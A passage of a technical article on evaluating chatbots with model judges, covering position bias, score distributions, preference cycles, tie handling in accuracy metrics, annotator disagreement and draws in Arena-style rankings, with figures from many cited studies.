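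Irrelevant factors can affect scores too. Judges often choose a score from a list of descriptions, which makes the task like a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges such lists in ten orders, so that each of the five scores appeared equally often in each place. A judge with no position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost unbiased. Telling judges to ignore the order made no real difference, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

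When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, their order also affected the scores. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

These biases affected some responses' scores more than others, so they could change which response won. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over all ten orders instead of using the normal one, the top response out of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. They attribute this to the order of the list, but some of the changes may be broken ties, since a single order gives mostly whole-number scores and an average over ten can separate responses that had tied. For the judges whose agreement with human ratings improved, averaging over three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that all ten gave.

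### Reading the whole distribution of scores

A developer can also break ties while still showing the judge one response at a time, by reading its probabilities for every score on the scale, much as SCOPE does for the letters A and B. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to the rice answers:

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Printed score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 3.7 |
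| Answer B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |

The judge prints its most probable score, which is 4 for both. The mean weights each score by its probability, so for A it is 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.7. B has the higher mean. The probabilities also show how weak the preference is. If the developer drew one score at random from each row, B would score higher 51% of the time and A 12%, and they would tie 37% of the time.

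In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared using the mean with using the most probable answer, across four judges and two benchmarks in which each pair has a preferred response. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered several ways of scoring and comparing responses. The table shows the results for two judges that scored single responses from 1 to 9 without explaining their reasoning first. A tie counts as half right.

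| Judge | Benchmark | Printed score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on RewardBench came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the right response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties added 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain in accuracy. Llama's printed scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the right response in 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

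Giving the judge more scores to choose from was a less reliable way to reduce ties. On a 99-point scale, Llama's printed scores tied less often (24% of pairs), but GPT-4o's tied slightly more often (20%). A longer scale doesn't help much if the judge keeps using the same few numbers, as GPT-5 did when it used only about 20 of 101 possible scores.

The mean is less informative when a judge reasons before scoring, because the reasoning narrows the score distribution around one view. Asking GPT-4o to explain briefly before scoring cut the distribution's standard deviation by more than half. Doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B lowered the mean's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%. This could limit the method's use with newer models, many of which reason at length before answering.

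Girrbach and colleagues also tried the mean, but it didn't work for every judge. Across ten sets of pairs, it raised average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1-70B, a model trained specifically to judge. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 74% to 64%. Another specialized judge, Prometheus, did not follow the instruction to answer with only a score, so the method failed completely. Training a small classifier on the model's internal activations worked better for these two. It reached 78% for Qwen3-14B and 73% for Prometheus, compared with 66% for Prometheus's printed scores.

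A developer who can't see a judge's probabilities can ask for several scores and average them as a rough substitute. Landesberg did this on 500 prompts. With one score per response, at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores reduced this to 29%, but raised accuracy in choosing the best response only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Mean scores may also resist distractors, since the judge still sees each response alone. Tripathi and colleagues weighted scores by their probabilities, but so many of their pairs had identical scores that they presumably rounded the results. An unrounded mean might reflect small effects of tone as well as small differences in quality.

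### When people score and compare

The best-known comparison of the two formats for human judges is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). It is now fairly old, and it used responses from Alpaca-7B, a small, early instruction-following model. People scored single responses from 1 to 7 and independently compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The team then checked whether the scores implied the same result as the comparison.

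| Result | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the scores only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats conflicted on 59% of pairs, but in three quarters of these conflicts one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the rest, the formats favored opposite responses. GPT-3.5's scores and comparisons conflicted about as often (58% of pairs) and favored opposite responses on 9% of pairs. All of its ties in the comparisons came from swapping the order of the two responses.

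Much of the human conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices between responses with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1% of the time. The two formats therefore disagreed about as often as one person disagreed with the majority. Different people may also have supplied the scores and the comparisons for a given pair, which would add to the apparent conflict.

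People are inconsistent even when the format stays the same. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Bansal and colleagues likewise found that responses were closer in perceived quality when scoring and comparing gave conflicting results.

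The format can still change what people pay attention to. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People scoring them separately marked the denser response down heavily for not following the instructions and gave the other an average score. A developer who wants responses that follow instructions would prefer the scores, while one who wants engaging responses might prefer the comparison.

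The closest later test concerns experts' aesthetic judgments, not chatbot responses. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 with scores.

Annotators used the 1-to-5 scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If a harsh annotator scores one answer and a generous annotator scores the other, the difference in scores may reflect the annotators more than the answers. A developer can avoid this by having the same person score both answers or by adjusting for each person's average.

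Comparisons did not remove such differences between annotators, whose tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group, which the paper takes as a sign that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. But those annotators may also have been less attentive or had different tastes.

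## How response options create or remove preference cycles

Comparing responses in pairs can produce a contradiction that scoring them one at a time cannot. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 put three responses in order, but a judge who compares the same responses in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This preference cycle leaves no best response, and researchers often treat such cycles as a sign of an unreliable judge. But the number of cycles also depends on the response options the judge is given, so a judge's cycle rate means little unless we know those options.

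### Counting the possible patterns

Suppose three responses are equally good, and a judge who has to name a winner flips a fair coin for each comparison. The three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. In six of them, one response wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins, which gives a ranking. In the other two, each response wins once, which gives a cycle. The judge therefore produces a cycle a quarter of the time, despite having no preference among the responses. With four equal responses, at least one cycle appears 62.5% of the time, and with five, 88% of the time.

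A tie option reduces the number of cycles. If a judge comparing three responses in pairs calls each pair a tie with probability t and flips a coin otherwise, a cycle can appear only when all three comparisons have a winner. The probability of a cycle therefore falls from 1/4 to (1 − t)³/4, which is about 3% at t = 0.5.

But ties also make new inconsistencies possible. Each comparison now has three possible outcomes, so the three comparisons among three responses can produce 27 patterns. The table sorts these into four kinds and shows how often each appears when the responses are equal and the judge answers at random.

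| Pattern | Example | Number of patterns | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent ranking | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | 13 | 75% | 58.4% | 40.6% | 56.6% |
| Threshold pattern | A ties B, B ties C, A beats C | 6 | 0% | 9.6% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| Broken chain | A beats B, B beats C, A ties C | 6 | 0% | 19.2% | 18.8% | 4.8% |
| Cycle | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 2 | 25% | 12.8% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

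We should expect the six threshold patterns from a judge who notices only differences above a certain size. Luce's coffee drinker, for example, can't tell neighboring cups apart but can tell the first from the last. Luce called this kind of order a semiorder.

The remaining eight patterns are inconsistent even for such a judge. If A exceeds B and B exceeds C, each by more than the threshold, then A exceeds C by more than twice the threshold, so the judge should notice the difference. A judge whose threshold varies from pair to pair could still produce a broken chain, for example if A and C are organized so differently that they are hard to compare. But no threshold can produce a cycle if every winner the judge names really is better.

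Whether a tie option appears to help therefore depends on what a researcher counts. For the random judge in the table, going from no ties to t = 0.5 cuts the rate of cycles from 25% to 3% but raises the rate of all inconsistent patterns, cycles included, from 25% to 59%.

Several studies use the broader count. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, measures incoherence by the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Changing one verdict can repair any of the 14 inconsistent patterns, so a threshold pattern gets the same score as a cycle.

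### Noise, position bias and conflicting criteria

Random errors can produce cycles even when the responses differ in quality. If the better response wins each comparison with probability p, three responses form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 21% at p = 0.7 and 9% at p = 0.9. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict raises p and removes many of these cycles. Repetition doesn't help when the responses are exactly equal, because the majority of any odd number of fair coin flips is also a fair coin flip. The developer then has to check how close the vote was and record a tie.

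Position bias can create cycles or hide them. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if the developer shows A before B, B before C and C before A. If the developer always uses alphabetical order, the same judge will rank the responses A, B, C and look consistent. Asking in both orders and recording contradictions as ties removes the cycle, but those ties can produce threshold patterns, because a response then wins only if the judge's preference for it outweighs the position bias.

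Cycles can also arise without noise or position bias when a judge weighs several criteria differently in different pairs. For example, a judge may prefer the response with fewer minor errors, but choose the shorter response when the error counts differ by only one.

| Response | Minor errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 |
| B | 1 | 200 |
| C | 2 | 100 |

A judge compares three answers. A has 300 words and no errors, B has 200 words and one error, and C has 100 words and two errors. The judge prefers B to A and C to B because they are shorter, but prefers A to C because it has two fewer errors. A tie option won't remove this cycle, since the judge has a clear reason for every choice. Weighing errors against length at a fixed rate would remove it. If each error counted as 150 extra words, the totals would be 300 for A, 350 for B and 400 for C, and A would rank first with the lowest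 total.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, describe another version, in which a response wins by being better on two of three criteria. With three responses, each can then beat one rival and lose to the other, as in the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in the results of language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It compared models two at a time, treating three measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as votes on which model was better. A measure counted as an abstention if the models were nearly level on it. The study found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. It searched many combinations of measures and models, so the result shows that cycles exist in real data, but not that they are common.

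A developer can partly separate preference cycles caused by noise, position bias and conflicting criteria by repeating comparisons and swapping the positions of the responses. Cycles from noise should run in either direction and often disappear when the comparisons are repeated. Cycles from position bias should break up or turn into ties after a swap, while cycles from conflicting criteria should come back in the same direction each time.

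### Cycles become more common as responses get closer

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. This benchmark ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. They showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders, averaged its probability of preferring a given response, and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They also reported results without this tie band.

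The team chose four sets of three chatbots, using AlpacaEval win rates (in brackets) to decide which were close. The table shows the share of prompts on which the judge's three verdicts were inconsistent.

| Chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart: GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
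| One far ahead: GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| One far behind: Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close: Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three chatbots were close, with or without the tie band. Noise would produce this pattern, since p is nearer to one half for close pairs.

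However, most violations with the tie band are not cycles. Xu and colleagues count all 14 inconsistent patterns, including the six threshold patterns (two of the 14 entries in their published list seem to be misprints). Without the band, essentially the only possible violation is a cycle. Any cycle that appears with the band also appears without it, so for the close chatbots, at most 23 of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 violations can be cycles. By the same reasoning, in every set, at least 90% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations involve ties.

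GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of actual cycles doesn't make it a good judge. On over 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the responses changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging the two orders mostly canceled this position bias, so the result depended on other fixed biases, such as favoring longer responses. A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, because responses can be ranked by length.

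Their second measure works without ties. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict the judge's probability on one pair from its probabilities on the other two, then measures how far the judge's actual probability is from the prediction. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, which multiply to about 9.3 to 1, so the model predicts 0.90 for A over C. If the judge's actual probability is only 0.6, the measure records a deviation, even though the judge still ranks them A, B, C.

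The team calculates this deviation for each of the three pairs and averages the results. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average rose from 0.112 when the chatbots were far apart to 0.143 when they were all close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was much higher but stayed between 0.259 and 0.265. The tie band therefore does not fully explain the effect of closeness on GPT-4-Turbo.

To see how much position bias contributes, Xu and colleagues separated out the prompts on which all three of the judge's preferences stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. For the closely matched chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on only one of these 217 prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Position bias probably explains some of this difference, but preferences that stay the same after a swap are also more likely to come from pairs with a clear difference in quality.

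The team also tried different prompts on the close chatbots. Giving the judge a checklist of specific questions had little effect, reducing the number of violations from 68 to 64. Having it reason before answering increased them to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie band. Adding a tie option to the reasoning prompt raised the count without the band from 47 to 92, but slightly lowered the count with the band, from 153 to 144. Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing ties makes cyclic judgments more likely. However, the tie option makes 12 more inconsistent patterns possible, all of which count as violations, and these may account for the entire increase.

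### How combining two orders affects consistency

The way a developer combines the two orders can matter more than the choice of judge. In their study of score distributions, Wang and colleagues measured how often triples of MT-Bench responses were inconsistent, counting threshold patterns as inconsistent. Each cell gives the rate when the judge reasoned first, followed by the rate when it didn't.

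| How the developer decides the winner | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Take a verdict in each order, and record a tie if they disagree | 2.6%, 2.2% | 23.4%, 21.8% |
| Average the judge's probabilities over both orders | 0.7%, 0.3% | 4.0%, 2.3% |
| Score each response alone, and ask which would more often get the higher score | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.1%, 0.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the probabilities removed more than four fifths of the inconsistencies. Reasoning made both judges less consistent in every case where it changed their inconsistency rate, as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests. This may be because reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities, as it did for single-response scores.

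The last row can be nonzero because it compares whole distributions of scores. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7. A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. All three have a mean of 5, so comparing means would give a three-way tie instead of a cycle.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted threshold patterns separately from cycles and broken chains, and found that most inconsistencies were threshold patterns. For each outcome (A, B or a tie), the team added the judge's probabilities across both presentation orders, then chose the outcome with the largest total. The usual procedure is to record a tie when the two orders disagree. The table shows the share of four-response sets with at least one inconsistent triple. These rates are higher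 than rates per triple because each set contains four triples.

| Judge | Usual procedure | Added probabilities | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 76% |

Flipping a coin for every tie might have achieved nearly the same reductions. A threshold pattern has two ties, so the coins can fall in four ways, only one of which makes a cycle. Coin flips would therefore remove three quarters of the threshold patterns, although they would also create some cycles among triples the judge had called all equal.

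Accuracy also rose by 1 to 7 percentage points, but a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy too. Comparing these results with random tie-breaking would show how much information the probabilities add.

The TrustJudge team's results also cast some doubt on conflicting criteria as the main cause. If judges were inconsistent mostly because they mixed criteria, asking about one criterion at a time should make them more consistent. But when the team asked separately about factuality, coherence and helpfulness, Llama-3.1-70B was inconsistent on 44.7% of sets of four with the usual procedure, compared with 7.2% in the main test. Perhaps it called more ties on the narrower questions, as some judges did in the advertising study when asked only about helpfulness. The two tests used different sets of responses, though, so their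 rates are not strictly comparable.

Most of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026, but later work also finds cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It excludes some triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. If the rates are shares of the remaining triples, random choice would produce cycles in more than 25% of them, so all three judges did much better than chance. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), cycles and position effects occur mostly in close pairs, and one recent test found that even top models fail on roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

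### Removing inconsistent verdicts from training data

Developers sometimes train a small judge on a larger one's verdicts, and the small judge may then learn to be inconsistent in the same way. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by cleaning the verdicts first. Their larger judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 chatbots' responses to each prompt, and the cleaning had four steps:

1. **Draw the verdicts as a graph.** Each response is a point. If the same response wins in both orders, an arrow runs from the loser to the winner. If the verdicts disagree, the arrow runs both ways.
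2. **Find groups with loops.** These are groups in which someone following the arrows can get from any response to any other and back again.
3. **Rank each group.** The response with the most incoming arrows comes first, and responses with equal numbers tie.
4. **Remove conflicting verdicts.** The team keeps only the verdicts that agree with the new ranking.

The cleaning removed about 20% of the verdicts. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full or the cleaned data and tested it on the responses of seven other chatbots. They measured inconsistency as the share of responses that belonged to a looped group of three or more, excluding groups in which every pair tied. This share averaged 64.3% after training on the full data and 50.5% after training on the cleaned data. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect.

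These percentages are much higher than those in the other studies because one loop can include many responses. If a judge ranks seven responses correctly but can't separate neighbors, two-way arrows link each response to the next, so all seven belong to one group and the measure gives 100%. Yet only five of the 35 triples are inconsistent, all five are threshold patterns, and there are no cycles.

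The cleaning may also have worked mainly by removing position bias. When two verdicts on a pair disagree, at most one can match the new ranking, so the method always removes at least one. The team could have checked this by training another model after removing only the verdicts that changed with the order of the pair.

Greater consistency improved accuracy only slightly, with agreement with human annotators rising from 66.5% to 67.1%. When the team repeated the experiment with a tie option in the prompt, the average gain in consistency fell from about 13 points to 3 for models trained and tested on the same kind of prompts. Qwen2.5-Max also looked less consistent with the tie option (77% of responses in looped groups, compared with 68% without it), as expected from a measure that counts threshold patterns.

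### What a reward model does with a cycle

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A loss function that allows for ties doesn't change this, because each response still has only one reward.

When judges' preferences form a cycle, the reward model can only approximate them. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 70% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair. If the figures are instead 80%, 80% and 60%, the best fit ranks A first and C last. It predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%, although judges preferred C to A 60% of the time.

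*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a way to measure what a single ranking leaves out, by splitting a set of comparisons into a part that fits one ranking and parts that form cycles. If the cyclic parts are large, no set of rewards will fit the judgments well.

Whether losing the circular part is harmful depends on where it came from. If three equal responses formed a cycle by chance, giving them equal rewards corrects the error. Averaging helped in this way when Xu and colleagues combined the verdicts on all 805 prompts. With both orders averaged, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots, although the rankings still depended on which chatbot served as the baseline. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for length.

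If the cycle came from conflicting criteria, the average hides the judge's real preferences. In the example with errors and word counts, a reward model might learn that all three responses are equally good, even though the judge would firmly prefer A to C. Many datasets also contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so a developer can't tell whether the judge would have produced a cycle.

General preference models, which Wang and colleagues mention in their discussion of cycles, can represent a cycle because they take two responses together as input and predict which one will win, without assuming a ranking. The policy then needs a goal other than maximizing reward, such as winning at least half the time against any other policy. For three responses in an evenly balanced cycle, such a policy would give each response a third of the time.

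## How the format changes a judge's measured accuracy

Most of the accuracy figures in the last three sections came from comparing a model judge's verdicts with reference labels, often human ones. If the annotators could call a tie and the judge could not, or if one side called far more ties than the other, an evaluator has to decide how to score the mismatches, and that decision can change which judge appears more accurate.

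Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, naming a winner on 70 and calling the other 30 ties. Two model judges then compare the same pairs, with the option to call a tie. Judge X never calls one. On the 70 pairs with a human winner, it agrees with the annotators on 56 and disagrees on 14. On the same 70 pairs, Judge Y agrees on 42, picks the other response on four and calls 24 ties. It also calls ties on 24 of the 30 pairs that the annotators called ties.

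| How the evaluator handles ties | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that either side called a tie | 80% | 91% |
| Drop human ties, and count the judge's ties as errors | 80% | 60% |
| Drop human ties, and count the judge's ties as half right | 80% | 77% |
| Keep all pairs, and require the same answer | 56% | 66% |
| Keep all pairs, with half credit if only one side called a tie | 71% | 81% |

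X scores higher under two of these rules and Y under three, although neither judge's verdicts have changed. SCOPE used a version of the first rule, TrustJudge counted ties as errors when the reference had a winner, and Bansal and colleagues used the last rule, so accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a verdict on every pair should prefer X, while someone who plans to discard ties and train on the rest would get cleaner labels from Y.

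A judge that gets half credit for a tie earns what it would average by flipping a coin. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models and model judges, extends this idea to larger sets, mostly of four responses with one correct answer. When a judge rated each response separately and the correct one tied for the top score, the judge earned a half, a third or a quarter of a point, depending on how many responses tied. A judge that rated all four the same would score 25%, the same as guessing. *RewardBench 2* also tested each language model by having it pick the best of the four directly, and reported the higher of the two scores. Two neighboring models in its ranking may therefore have answered in different formats.

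### When more than one answer is reasonable

Giving people and the judge the same forced choice avoids these mismatches, but it records only one option even when someone finds both reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied questions to which a person or a model may find more than one answer reasonable. They distinguish the option a judge picks from its response set, which is all the options it considers reasonable. When the question is which rice answer is better, the response set could be A alone, B alone or both.

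Their model describes how response sets become forced choices:

O = F(Eθ*)

- **θ\*** lists the share of people with each response set when they answer carefully.
- **E**, the error matrix, gives the chance that someone with one response set reports another, for example through inattention.
- **F**, the forced-choice matrix, gives the chance that someone with each reported set picks each option.
- **O** lists the share of people who pick each option, which is all that an evaluator sees.

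Suppose 20% of people accept only A, 10% accept only B and 70% accept both, and nobody makes mistakes, so E changes nothing. When people who accept both have to choose, they pick A 80% of the time because its two-hour limit seems safer. A's share is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 76%.

A model judge, asked many times, might have the same response sets in the same proportions but break ties in favor of the answer that is quicker to read, picking A in only 20% of ties. Its share for A would be 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 34%. The majority label would then be A for people and B for the judge, so an evaluator would mark the judge wrong, although it accepts each answer exactly as often as people do.

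Conversely, a judge that accepts only A 76% of the time, only B 24% of the time and never both would match the human choices perfectly, even though people accept B 80% of the time. Human error distorts the choices further. If a tenth of the people who would accept both overlook B's merits and report only A, A's share of the human choices rises from 76% to 77.4%.

Forced choices alone can't recover the response sets, for much the same reason they couldn't separate the pools of judges earlier. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined option such as "Maybe" or "Tie" and telling raters when they must use it. An ordinary tie button doesn't fully solve this, because someone who finds both "A is better" and "tie" reasonable still has to pick one. Where adding an option isn't enough, they recommend asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable. The evaluator can then compare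 how often people and the judge include each option.

The team tested this on 11 existing rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. They took the judge that scored best on each measure of agreement and checked how well it could decide which outputs to block and estimate how many outputs had some property, such as toxicity. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

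An earlier run of the experiments, with eight judges, shows how much models differ in breaking ties. Guerdan and colleagues asked each judge the same questions in both formats, ten times per item. They estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of news summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one of the forced-choice measures, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

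The evidence about people in these experiments is weaker because the existing datasets recorded only forced choices. The team had to assume how often people would have accepted an option they did not pick, and it tried the range of rates it had measured in the judges. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of answers instead of the majority labels, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed rate reached about 20% to 30%. If people usually accept unpicked options less often than that, an evaluator loses little by using this measure.

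The test also favored response sets, because the team scored both practical jobs against them. That scoring suits a developer who wants to block anything that many people could reasonably call toxic. But if a platform removes a comment only when most moderators choose "toxic" over "not toxic", forced-choice agreement is the right measure. A developer who is unsure can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the team's simulations, doing this for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

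### When annotators disagree with each other

Even if each person accepts only one answer, different people may accept different ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The team called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight, which was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

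The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and interpretation, not from annotators' mistakes.

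That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. In one of their examples, one response is seven times as long as the other, so length is an easy explanation for the disagreement even if an annotator was careless. Without repeat judgments from the same people, the data also can't show how many of these disagreements would last.

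Whatever the cause, a model judge treated divided pairs much like clear ones. The table shows how often the judge named a winner when given a standard prompt that allows ties.

| What the annotators said | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

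The judge called ties more often where most annotators had, especially on MultiPref. It therefore had some ability to recognize responses that people find equal, but little ability to recognize those that people disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a pair a tie when annotators are divided, but this is debatable. If three annotators out of four prefer A, then "A" is the best guess about the next person's answer, and "tie" is an opinion that perhaps none of them holds. The most accurate record would be the three-to-one split, which a judge can't express by choosing A, B or a tie. Measured accuracy gives no incentive to report the split, since a judge that always names the majority's choice gets a perfect score against majority labels.

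The practical harm is clearer when a judge consistently takes one side. On diverging MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The team also used a reward model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. In 21 of the top 50, the issue was whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's own judge favored compliance every time. In six ambiguous cases, one chatbot asked the user to clarify, and it lost five. A developer whose chatbot refuses or asks for clarification by policy therefore loses points on questions where people are split. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. This would be fairer to those developers, but the benchmarks would no longer measure how chatbots handle contested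 requests.

Reward models showed a similar pattern. The team trained one to predict HelpSteer2's scores, and it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the most strongly divided ones. The team describes the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed preferences, though for this model 1.22 is about halfway between the averages for agreed preferences and ties.

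A small margin still did not help identify pairs that strongly divided people. On a measure where 0.5 means chance, the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The team's best alternatives, which predict a range of opinions about each response instead of a single reward, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. They were about as accurate as the ordinary models at predicting which response people preferred. Even these alternatives would miss many divided pairs or wrongly flag many others.

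### Draws in public rankings

The same question about ties arises in public rankings, on a much larger scale. A draw on Arena could mean that two chatbots are equally capable, or only that the user's prompt didn't reveal a difference between them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues analyzed three sets of Arena votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), covering 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 searches and 30,000 conversations about images. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set.

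Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence of equal ability. In Elo, which comes from chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A chatbot rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to score 0.64 on average. If the two draw, the higher-rated chatbot has done worse than expected, so its rating falls and its opponent's rises.

To test this assumption, Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with the usual updates and once without updating on draws, though they still predicted the draws. Ignoring draws in the updates improved accuracy by an average of about 3% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These are relative gains. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.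 Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer updates.

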